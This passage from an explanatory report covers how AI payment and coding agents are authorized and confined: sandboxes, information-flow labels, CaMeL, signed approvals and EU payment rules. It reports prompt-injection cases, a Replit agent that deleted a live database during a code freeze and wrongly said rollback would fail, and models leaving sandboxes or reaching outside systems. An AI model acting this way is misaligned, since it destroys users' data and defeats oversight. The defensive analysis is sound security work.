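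Shivakumar and colleagues deduct each attempt from the allowance before the tool runs and never restore it, even if the payment fails. ToolFence restores the allowance if it can confirm that the action did not happen, but keeps the reservation if the outcome is unknown. That seems better for payments, because a request that times out may still have reached the bank.

The total also has to cover every agent working on the task. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegating authority between agents, a token's budget limits only that token, and other software has to track total spending. Five subagents, each holding a token with a $250 budget, could together spend $1,250 unless that software stopped them.

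*Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, instead divides the budget. If a parent with $250 gives a subagent $100, the parent has $150 left. An early version let a parent increase its own budget by giving a subagent a negative amount. The developers fixed this in the next version.

Editing a limited-use permission can also have unexpected effects. Suppose a policy permits one payment to the plumber and, further down the list, one to the electrician. The user broadens the first permission to cover either of them. If the agent pays the electrician first, the system uses up the broadened permission. Only the electrician's permission is left, so the agent can pay the electrician again but can't pay the plumber. Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for such changes. Among 51 test revisions, it approved all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

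Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. For money, adding up the payments is easy, but choosing the right limit is hard. A $250 daily limit would let a compromised agent spend $198 a day, or $5,940 in 30 days, and would prevent an uncompromised agent from paying fifty genuine $99 invoices in one day.

*Sapien* describes a more precise kind of rule, which bases permission on what the agent has already seen. In its example, an agent must first list the user's transactions, and can then send money only to people who appear in the past week's list, in matching amounts. A similar rule could allow one payment for each unpaid invoice in the shop's accounts. The agent could then pay all fifty genuine invoices, but it could also pay a fake one already entered in the accounts.

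## Sandboxes and data-flow rules

A check on tool calls can keep a running total of payments, but it covers only what the model requests. If the payment assistant runs a permitted shell command to convert an invoice into text, that command can start other programs that act without making any tool calls. The assistant may also have permission to read Ana's bank statement and to send email. Each call passes its check, but together they can email her statement to a stranger.

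Engineers deal with the first problem by running commands in a sandbox. For the second, they track where data came from and who may receive it.

### How a sandbox confines a command

A program cannot write to a disk or open a network connection by itself. It has to ask the operating system, which can refuse. A sandbox uses this in four steps:

1. The harness starts a command with limits attached, such as write access to one project folder and no network.
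2. When the command tries to change a file or open a connection, the operating system compares the attempt with those limits.
3. If the attempt goes beyond them, the operating system returns an error.
4. If the command starts another program, the same limits apply to that program and to anything it starts in turn.

A sandbox without network access would have protected the players in Wauters's browser game who approved `npm run analyze`. The script would have started but failed to connect to the outside server.

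A subagent's commands face the same limits as its parent's if the harness runs both in the same sandbox. OpenCode's plan mode once failed because the harness didn't copy a ban on editing from the parent to the subagent. A read-only sandbox around both agents would have blocked the edits anyway.

### Codex's sandbox and approval policy

Codex has separate settings for what a command can do and when it must ask the user for approval. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the usual mode for local work lets Codex read files, edit the project folder and run routine commands there without prompts, and Codex asks when it needs to go further. The table shows what happens under four combinations of these settings when a command needs the internet and the user has not turned on network access.

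| Sandbox | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never ask | The command cannot connect |
| Project folder writable | Ask when needed | Codex asks for approval |
| Project folder writable | Never ask | The command cannot connect |
| None (full access) | Never ask | The command connects |

The third row suits an overnight job because nobody has to answer a prompt, and the job fails closed if it needs something outside the sandbox. In the fourth row, "never ask" removes the last check. The same approval setting can therefore be fairly safe or very risky, depending on the sandbox.

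According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex keeps the folders for version history and its own configuration read-only, even in a writable project. Otherwise, an agent might be able to loosen the settings for its next session. In the cloud version, the setup phase can use secrets such as passwords, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. An agent misled by a malicious file therefore cannot leak them.

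The sandbox confines local commands, but a call to a connected app takes effect on somebody else's computer, so Codex relies on approvals for those calls. It always asks for approval when the tool's supplier has labeled the tool destructive.

If a user turns on network access without also turning on the separate filter for web addresses, commands can connect to anything. OpenAI allows its own staff to use only the two sandboxed modes and requires approval for unfamiliar web domains.

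### Twelve coding agents under three policies

Restrictions like these cost something even when nobody is attacking. In an August 2026 study, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured that cost for 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts per task at each of three policy levels:

- **Open:** the agent had full administrator rights, a writable file system and unrestricted internet access.
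- **Ordinary user:** the agent lost its administrator rights.
- **Strict:** the agent also had a mostly read-only file system and could reach only 205 approved web domains and the servers of its own harness's maker.

The models were three versions of GPT-5.6, four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5), Grok 4.5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax M3. The operating system applied the restrictions to every program an agent started. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out through ordinary error messages.

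All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more under the strict policy, but the balance varied. The table shows the extremes.

| Model | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 percentage points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 percentage points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 percentage points | +21.4% |

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strict policy, for example because they required installing a program in a protected folder. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the strict policy. About three quarters of the loss came from removing administrator rights, the mildest restriction. This is encouraging for a company whose agents already run as ordinary users, since the additional limits on files and network lowered success by only 1.8 percentage points.

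The agents rarely gave up. Of the additional failures, about 59% were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Davidovich and colleagues also ran two tasks 100 times each under the open and strict policies, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The median cost of both tasks roughly tripled under the strict policy, almost entirely because the agent built its own replacements for tools or data it could no longer get. It still succeeded 84% of the time on one task, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%.

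The study also counted actions that the operating system refused. Under the strict policy, about a third of the attempts with complete records (675 of 2,051) included at least one refusal. The network limit was the most common cause, and an agent that hit it did so 10.5 times on average. Most of the refused actions were probably harmless software downloads, and none was a successful breach.

Davidovich and colleagues say they measured how the policy affected performance, not how well it provided security. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little. The performance losses are slightly overstated because some of the benchmark's automatic checks rejected valid solutions that agents saved in an unexpected folder.

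### Approved websites and wrong settings

The strict policy would not reliably have kept data private. It stopped agents from changing most files but let them read any file on the machine that an ordinary user could. Its approved domains included GitHub and every address ending in `amazonaws.com`, where Amazon hosts storage for its customers. A list like this blocks an attacker's own web server, but an attacker can open an account with an approved service and have the agent send data to it. To prevent a leak, the policy would have to restrict which accounts the agent can use or stop it from reading sensitive files.

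A sandbox also depends on its operator configuring it correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a test environment that was supposed to be offline was mistakenly connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

Davidovich and colleagues sensibly guarded against this kind of error by having a program try the forbidden operations before each run. The run went ahead only if all of them failed.

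The model's behavior matters more when a sandbox has gaps. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of Anthropic's test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted SaaStr's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, had been building software with the agent on Replit, a coding platform. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the company as the party harmed.

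According to SFist (2025), the agent had also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." It later wrote that it had "panicked", though that explanation may not be accurate. Lemkin's instructions were only text for the model to follow, and no check stopped the agent from using its access to delete live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". Under that arrangement, the agent works with a credential for a test database, so the same deletion command would destroy only test data. The production database would reject the credential whether or not anyone had announced a freeze.

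A sandbox alone might not have helped, because an agent that builds database software usually needs a connection to a database. The credential itself has to limit what the agent can do, just as a payment token can be restricted to paying a specific plumber.

Even with separation, some approval is still needed because finished changes must eventually reach the live system. A person or another program must therefore hold the production credential. But approval can then happen once, at release, and the agent cannot skip it by failing to ask.

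Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. Replit announced better rollback and a planning-only mode.

### Private and public labels

Separate credentials don't help when an agent needs both private data and communication with outsiders. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling each piece of data and carrying the label along as the agent uses it. The idea is from the 1970s, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys its recent use for agents.

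The simplest version has two labels, public and private. When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label:

public ⊔ public = public

public ⊔ private = private

The symbol ⊔ is called a join. Under the sending rule, private data may not go to a public destination. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to review the plumber's work.

| Step | Label of the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's bank statement | Private | Allow |
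| Read the plumber's website | Public | Allow |
| Write a summary using both | Private ⊔ public = private | Allow |
| Show the summary to Ana | Private | Allow |
| Post the summary on a review site | Private | **Refuse** |

A check on the last call alone would have found ordinary text and a permitted website. The label also shows that part of the text came from a bank statement.

A second pair of labels, trusted and untrusted, helps against prompt injection. The user's request is trusted and a stranger's email is untrusted. If an agent decides to make a payment after reading that email, the decision is untrusted too, and the harness can block the payment.

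### FIDES and the problem of spreading labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a system that uses both kinds of label. FIDES can label private data with a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES enforces two main rules. An action with consequences must result from a trusted decision, and information may go only to people with permission to read it. These rules quickly become a nuisance when applied to an ordinary agent, because a single untrusted email in the conversation makes every later decision untrusted.

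FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the model that plans the work. For the request "summarize my top three emails and send them to Ben", it works as follows:

1. The planning model asks for the emails. FIDES stores the text under a name, such as `emails_0`, and shows the model only that name.
2. The planning model asks a second, isolated model to summarize `emails_0`. The second model has no tools, and FIDES stores its answer as `summary_0`.
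3. The planning model asks to send `summary_0` to Ben. FIDES inserts the text and checks that Ben may read it.

A malicious email can spoil the summary, but it cannot change the recipient or add another action, since the planning model never reads it.

Some tasks depend on what the emails contain. If Ana wants a calendar entry only when somebody has proposed a meeting, the planning model needs information from the emails to decide whether to create one. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's output to yes or no, which leaves little room to pass on a hidden instruction. An attacker could still cause a false yes, which is tolerable for a calendar entry but would be much worse for a payment.

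### What FIDES gained and lost in testing

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. The results below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The last column is a simple average of the no-attack success rates in the four environments.

| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
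| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules. With o1, a stronger model, the advantage was 16%. But a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would probably compare it with an agent that had no such rules. With GPT-4o, average success fell from 84% without the rules to 50% with FIDES.

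Costa and colleagues got the zero-attack result with nearly perfect labels, because they labeled a type of data untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This was a reasonable way to test enforcement, but a real company would have to decide what to trust without knowing where the attacks will come from.

Many of the lost banking tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. These tasks required the agent to read an untrusted file and follow its instructions, as paying a bill often does.

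An agent can also follow the rules and still make a poor decision. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent broke no rules when it looked only at trusted data such as amounts and dates, decided that a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password without reading the payment's description.

### Influence without copying

FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or processes, but it does not fully track what someone could infer from the agent's choices. If an assistant reads a private medical record and then books an appointment at a heart clinic, the booking reveals something about the record even if it contains none of its text. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking most public actions after the agent reads any private data.

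In tests reported in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data affected an action indirectly, and flagged 94 of 140 harmless cases in which the data had not affected the action. A newer tracker, NeuroTaint, missed 3 of the 40 and wrongly flagged 1 of the 140.

The same paper introduced NeuroTaint, so the comparison may favor it. NeuroTaint also wrongly flagged all 14 harmless examples in a harder group with several sources or overlapping topics, while FIDES flagged nine. It seems difficult to tell from the outside which text influenced a language model, and a system that flags uncertain cases will block some legitimate work.

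### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, is stricter about planning. One model sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads any outside data. For the plumber's bill, the program might look like this:

```
bill   = find_email("latest invoice from the plumber")
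amount = isolated_model("Extract the total", bill)
send_payment(payee="plumber", amount=amount)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, runs these lines and calls the tools. As in FIDES, an isolated model without tools handles the untrusted text. A malicious invoice can change the value of `amount`, but it cannot add a fourth line that pays somebody else.

A false amount would still be harmful, so the interpreter records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), one of CaMeL's successors, adds checks on the plan before it runs.

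CaMeL has resisted attacks well in later tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran it and a related defense, DRIFT, with five newer models. Most attack success rates were below 3%. With no defense, an attack on one of the models succeeded about 50% of the time. The agents completed fewer tasks with the defenses in place.

CaMeL's overhead is less clear. Davidovich and colleagues say the original paper reported that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and had a success rate several points lower. Li and colleagues attribute the nearly 13-fold slowdown in their ToolFence tests to CaMeL's programs, which are usually longer than an ordinary tool call. The token and slowdown figures measure different things on different setups, but either would matter to a company running thousands of tasks a day.

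### A gap between protected agents

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and its protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the details, a coordinator had them summarized, and a notification agent sent the message.

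The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data and kept it away from their planning models. The coordinator then put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its written request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added the email to its plan.

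There was no check at the handoff, where the "untrusted" label disappeared. Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that, under a mild assumption, any hierarchy of two or more agents that includes a tool with untrusted output can lose the protection, even if each agent has it individually.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two channels. Instructions from the coordinator go to the next agent's planning model, while untrusted data travels separately with its label attached. They tested it on an extended version of AgentDojo with five models:

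| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately already stopped nearly all the attacks in this benchmark, so Multi-CaMeL added little benefit on average. It would matter more against an attacker who deliberately targeted the gap. Agents also completed fewer tasks under Multi-CaMeL, though the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

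If the new electrician's account number appears only in an emailed invoice, a strict rule will refuse the payment. A better model can write a better plan, but that doesn't make the invoice trustworthy. Ana could still pay by confirming the account number herself, perhaps after a phone call. The harness would then need a reliable way to record that she had approved that number for that payment.

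## Carrying a person's approval to the point of action

Suppose Ana has phoned the new electrician and confirmed the account number on the emailed invoice. Her bank has no record of the call, and neither does the payment assistant's stored token. Ana's approval can protect her only if it reaches the bank in a form the bank can check and becomes invalid if the payment changes.

### Binding a yes to one payment

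In the general design, a program prepares the exact action without carrying it out. A person sees the action on a screen that the agent cannot control, then approves a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the action's details. The service that carries out the action checks the digest before acting.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, teaches a version of this for unattended software. For a $380 invoice, the prepared record might look like this:

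```
{
  "operation": "send_payment",
  "payee": "Electrician",
  "account": "ACCT-5521",
  "amount": "380.00 USD",
  "invoice": "77"
}
```

Let r be this record, H a standard hash function such as SHA-256, and d = H(r) the digest. The same record always produces the same digest, changing one character produces a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same digest.

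The bank sends the details to Ana's phone. She approves, and the phone signs d along with an expiry time and a nonce, a random value that the bank will accept only once. When a payment request r′ arrives, the bank first checks Ana's signature. It then pays only if H(r′) = d, the approval has not expired and the nonce is unused.

Suppose Ana approves at 14:00 and the approval lasts 15 minutes, as in UT Austin's example. Each row below shows what would happen to a request. Only in the fourth row has the first payment already been made.

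| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $380 to ACCT-5521 at 14:05 | Pay | Everything matches |
| $420 to ACCT-5521 at 14:05 | **Refuse** | The digest differs |
| $380 to another account at 14:05 | **Refuse** | The digest differs |
| $380 to ACCT-5521 again at 14:07 | **Refuse** | The nonce is used |
| $380 to ACCT-5521 at 14:20 | **Refuse** | The approval has expired |

If the electrician really has added $40 for a part, the assistant must prepare a new record and Ana must approve it. A discount to $360 would also need new approval, because the digest doesn't show whether a change is harmful.

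The bank has to compute H(r′) from the payment it is about to make. If it accepted a digest from the agent, the agent could attach the approved digest to a different payment. The phone likewise has to compute d from the details it displays. Otherwise, Ana could read "$380 to the electrician" and sign the digest of a payment to a stranger.

A matching digest also doesn't show that the payment is still needed. Ana might have paid the invoice through the bank's website at 14:03. UT Austin therefore recommends rechecking such conditions immediately before acting, and preparing a new request if any has changed. Its design also keeps a receipt of who approved the action and what happened. The receipt relies on outside records because the agent's own report is not evidence.

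The bank should still apply its ordinary limits after Ana says yes, because a valid signature does not show that a payment is allowed.

The same method works for email. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) describes a customer-support agent whose approvals cover the employee, the task, the support ticket and the exact message, including its recipients. Before the system sends a message, it checks all of these against one hash. The employee must also have signed in again shortly before approving. After trying the agent on test tickets, Stevens would let it send approved replies that contain no customer data. Even with these checks, replies with account data would remain drafts for an employee to send.

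### Pause and resume in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK carries an approval request through several agents, though not as far as the bank. Suppose a front-desk agent calls a payment agent as a tool, and the developer has marked `send_payment` as needing approval. According to OpenAI, the SDK handles the call in this order:

1. The payment agent requests the payment. The SDK records an interruption and does not run the tool.
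2. The run returns the pending request to the application, along with a saved state.
3. The application approves or rejects the request.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state.

OpenAI's *人机协作*, the Chinese edition of its guide to human review, explains that a nested agent's approval request appears on the outer run. The application has to record the answer in the outer run's state and resume from there. The developer can also require approval for calling a payment agent, but that approval does not cover the payments the agent later requests.

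In this case, the approval requirement still applies after delegation, whereas in OpenCode a parent agent's "ask" setting can disappear when a subagent takes over.

The pause also works for an overnight job. The application can store the state at 2:00, send a message to Ana's phone, and resume when she answers at 7:30. The invoice may have changed by then, so the payment tool should check it again.

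Ana is protected only if the developer marked the right tool as needing approval and the application sends the approval request to her. The SDK lets code answer some requests without a pause. OpenAI's `alwaysApprove` option keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run. If Ana's application used that option for the electrician's $380, a later payment to a stranger in the same run would go ahead without another request.

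The approval also stays inside the application, so the bank receives an ordinary token unless the developer adds something like the signed digest. Any program that can alter the stored state or use the token directly could bypass the pause, so the developer has to protect both.

AG-UI, a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, makes approval requests less dependent on one product's screen. A run that needs approval ends with an "interrupt" outcome, and the client starts a new run that carries the person's response. A phone app and a desktop program could therefore both handle approvals for the same agent. An older client that doesn't recognize interrupts might treat the run as finished. Ana then wouldn't see the request, but the money would stay in her account.

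### Detailed requests and a separate device

OAuth has two extensions that could take Ana's approval the rest of the way. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), usually known as RFC 9396, deals with coarse scopes such as `payments:send`. It lets an application describe what it wants in a field named `authorization_details`:

```
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
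  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "380.00"},
  "creditorName": "Electrician",
  "creditorAccount": {"id": "ACCT-5521"}
}]
```

The bank's authorization server can show Ana these details and issue a token that covers only them. The bank's payment service then compares each request with the token. This token carries the details themselves, so the bank doesn't need a digest to learn what Ana approved.

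RFC 9396 standardizes the format for authorization details but leaves most of their contents to each service. A server must refuse a type it doesn't recognize, so an application can request only restrictions that the bank supports. The standard does not make the token single-use, so the bank still has to record each payment.

The second extension is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, from the OpenID Foundation. An ordinary OAuth request sends the user's browser to the bank. This is awkward when the user isn't at the computer, and *The Agent Clicks Approve* showed that it is risky when the agent controls the browser.

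With CIBA, the assistant's software contacts the bank's authorization server directly and identifies Ana. The server sends a request to her phone and gives the software a reference number. The software then checks back at intervals or waits for the server to notify it. It gets a token only if Ana approves before the request expires.

The requesting software may write a short "binding message" for Ana's phone to display, which helps her match the request to what is happening on another device. Because the software writes it, a misled agent might influence the message. The amount and payee are safer in `authorization_details`, which RFC 9396 allows in CIBA requests. The bank can then enforce the same values it shows Ana.

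A separate phone does not stop someone from sending a user many unwanted requests until she approves one by mistake. As an optional defense, CIBA lets the user give the requesting software a secret code, which the server checks before it contacts her phone.

### Dynamic linking in EU payment law

European banks already have to bind approvals to payments. EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, meaning at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. Since 2019, a "dynamic linking" rule has tied that proof to the transaction.

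*Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards for payments, requires the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. If Ana approved €380 for the electrician, her code could not authorize €420, or €380 to somebody else.

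For a batch of online payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the named payees. Ana could use one code for €620 to approve €240 for the plumber and €380 for the electrician. If a program swapped the two amounts, the code would still meet the requirement as literally written, because the total and the payees would be the same. A digest of the whole list would reveal the swap.

Dynamic linking does not verify the reason for a payment, so a convincing fake invoice can still lead to a valid code. *Tech and data*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, cites European reports that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into starting payments themselves instead of attacking the authentication.

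The EU is replacing its payment rules. The compromise text of the new Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps dynamic linking for payment orders that a payer places remotely. It does not require strong authentication for payments that the payee initiates without the payer's involvement. However, setting up a mandate for such payments does require strong authentication if the payer does it online and the payment provider takes part.

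Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (merchant-initiated transaction), argues that agent developers cannot use the exemption for purchases made while the customer is away, because the agent buys at the customer's request and the customer is therefore involved. Berryman, who works in payments, thinks that a standing mandate given to the merchant itself would still qualify.

The text also exempts recurring bank transfers made under an agreement that sets their frequency and amounts. That might cover Ana's electricity bill, but probably not a payment to a new electrician her assistant finds. Further exemptions may follow for low-risk or small payments, so not every payment will need a fresh approval.

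None of this is law yet. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but Parliament still has to vote. In May, the chair of Parliament's economic committee said she would recommend accepting the text unchanged.

### Signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar binding to purchases made by agents, including those made after the buyer has left. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two signed records for a purchase. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket.

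The buyer approves these on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code with no language model. The specification treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker and requires all verification to happen in deterministic code.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to buy a drill and stays to confirm the purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the steps. The merchant signs a checkout for $95, and the agent passes it to the Trusted Surface. Ana sees the basket and confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The surface then signs a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, linked by a hash of the merchant's checkout. The company that supplies her payment details verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a token for the purchase. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the current basket, and its payment processor checks that the payment is for the same basket.

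If Ana is going to be away, she instead signs "open" mandates with limits, such as this type of drill for at most $100. These must include the agent's public key so that no other program can use them, and AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry. When the agent finds a drill, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check both sets of signatures and every limit that applies.

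| | Ana is present | Ana is absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she approves | One basket at $95 | Any basket within her limits |
| Who signs the final mandates | The Trusted Surface | The agent |
| Price rises to $98 | She must approve again | The purchase can go ahead |
| Price rises to $105 | She must approve again | The merchant refuses or asks for her |

The last cell uses the design's `unresolved_constraint` error, which a merchant or payment company can return to require Ana to approve the purchase directly.

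Some of AP2's protection depends on the agent's compliance rather than on signatures. To prevent duplicate purchases, AP2 requires the shopping agent not to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. A compromised agent could ignore that rule, so a merchant or payment company would have to keep its own record of used mandates to enforce it.

The protocol also allows a "Trusted Agent Provider" model, in which the company behind the agent signs with its own key instead of Ana's. The merchant can then verify that the company vouches for her approval, but not that she gave it. If the company's software shows the wrong basket, every later check will pass. The safeguard again depends largely on one product's screen, although the company has signed a statement it can later be held to.

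Version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so Ana's mandates do not yet give a subagent a standard way to show that it is acting within her limits.

### Who has adopted the mandates

The first version of AP2 focused on card payments with the buyer present, according to its original roadmap. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Two working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, are continuing to standardize the protocol, according to AP2's home page.

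Support at a launch does not show how many payments now carry mandates. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (October 2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing this information.

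Banks were still discussing the problem in late November. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Several other standards compete with AP2, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single one will win. A merchant may therefore have to verify several kinds of mandate, and could make a mistake with any of them.

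### What a person has actually approved

Even a perfectly bound approval covers only a description of an action, and the action can have effects the description leaves out. In Wauters's browser game, the command `npm run analyze` fooled most players. A digest of that command would have matched regardless of what the script behind it did. Including a hash of the script, as UT Austin's example does for quiz questions, would have helped, but the player would still have needed to understand what the script did.

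This problem is smaller for payments because the amount and payee describe most of what matters. For a command that changes many files, a reviewer is better off seeing the changes before approving them, as in Caper. In both cases, some effects remain hidden, since Ana can approve the right amount for the right electrician without learning that the repair was unnecessary.

Advance mandates raise a different objection because the user agrees to a set of objectives and never reviews the individual payments. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, argues that agents turn a one-off instruction into an ongoing mandate. One of its examples is an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order.

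AP2's limits make that consent narrower than a general payment token only if somebody sets them narrowly. Little can go wrong with an open mandate for one drill under $100. A mandate to settle invoices up to $5,000 from any sender would be valid with the same kind of signature but would protect Ana very little. For a new payee, it seems better to require her direct approval of the account number, even if she has approved a monthly total.

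Signed records should help after something goes wrong. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to focus on whether the user authorized the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. An exact approval records all three, while an open mandate may show only that they fell within Ana's limits. Neither record determines who should bear the loss, and AP2's specification doesn't include dispute procedures. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on December 2, 2026, Arzu Abbasova argues that regulation has yet to catch up with fraudsters who deceive the agent instead of the customer.

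### Saving approval for actions that matter

More agents also mean more approval requests, and approval fatigue makes each answer less reliable. UT Austin addresses this by matching the control to the consequences of the action. The examples below adapt its five levels to the payment assistant.

| Kind of effect | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Read an invoice | Automatic, with a limited credential |
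| Local and reversible | Rename a downloaded bill | Automatic, with a record of changes |
| Shared and reversible | Save a draft for colleagues | Notify people |
| Consequential outside the system | Pay the electrician | One person's exact approval |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete the payment records | Two people, or an emergency procedure |

Suppose a team of agents takes 1,000 actions: 900 observations, 80 local changes, 14 shared drafts, five payments and one deletion. Asking people to approve everything except observations would produce 100 requests. These levels would produce seven, one for each payment and two for the deletion, which is few enough that people might read them properly.

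This depends on classifying actions correctly, and a batch can make that harder. UT Austin sets its students a problem in which an agent is ready to publish grades for 120 people and one score changes after approval. If the approval covers a hash of the whole file, the change blocks all 120 grades. If it covers each grade separately, the agent can still publish the other 119, but the software has to track 120 approvals. For payments, blocking the batch is probably the better default, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one.

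A deadline should not weaken the rule. When the approver is unavailable, UT Austin's design stops and prepares the next request for review, and it never treats silence as permission. There can be a procedure for real emergencies, but it needs stronger identification, detailed logs and a review afterward.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action.

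The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A dialog that people approve out of habit would therefore be poor evidence of effective oversight, though the Act sets no acceptable error rate for the people in charge.

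Article 14 comes closest to a true approval boundary in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An assistant that only pays Ana's bills is probably not high-risk, so the payment rules matter more to her than Article 14 does.
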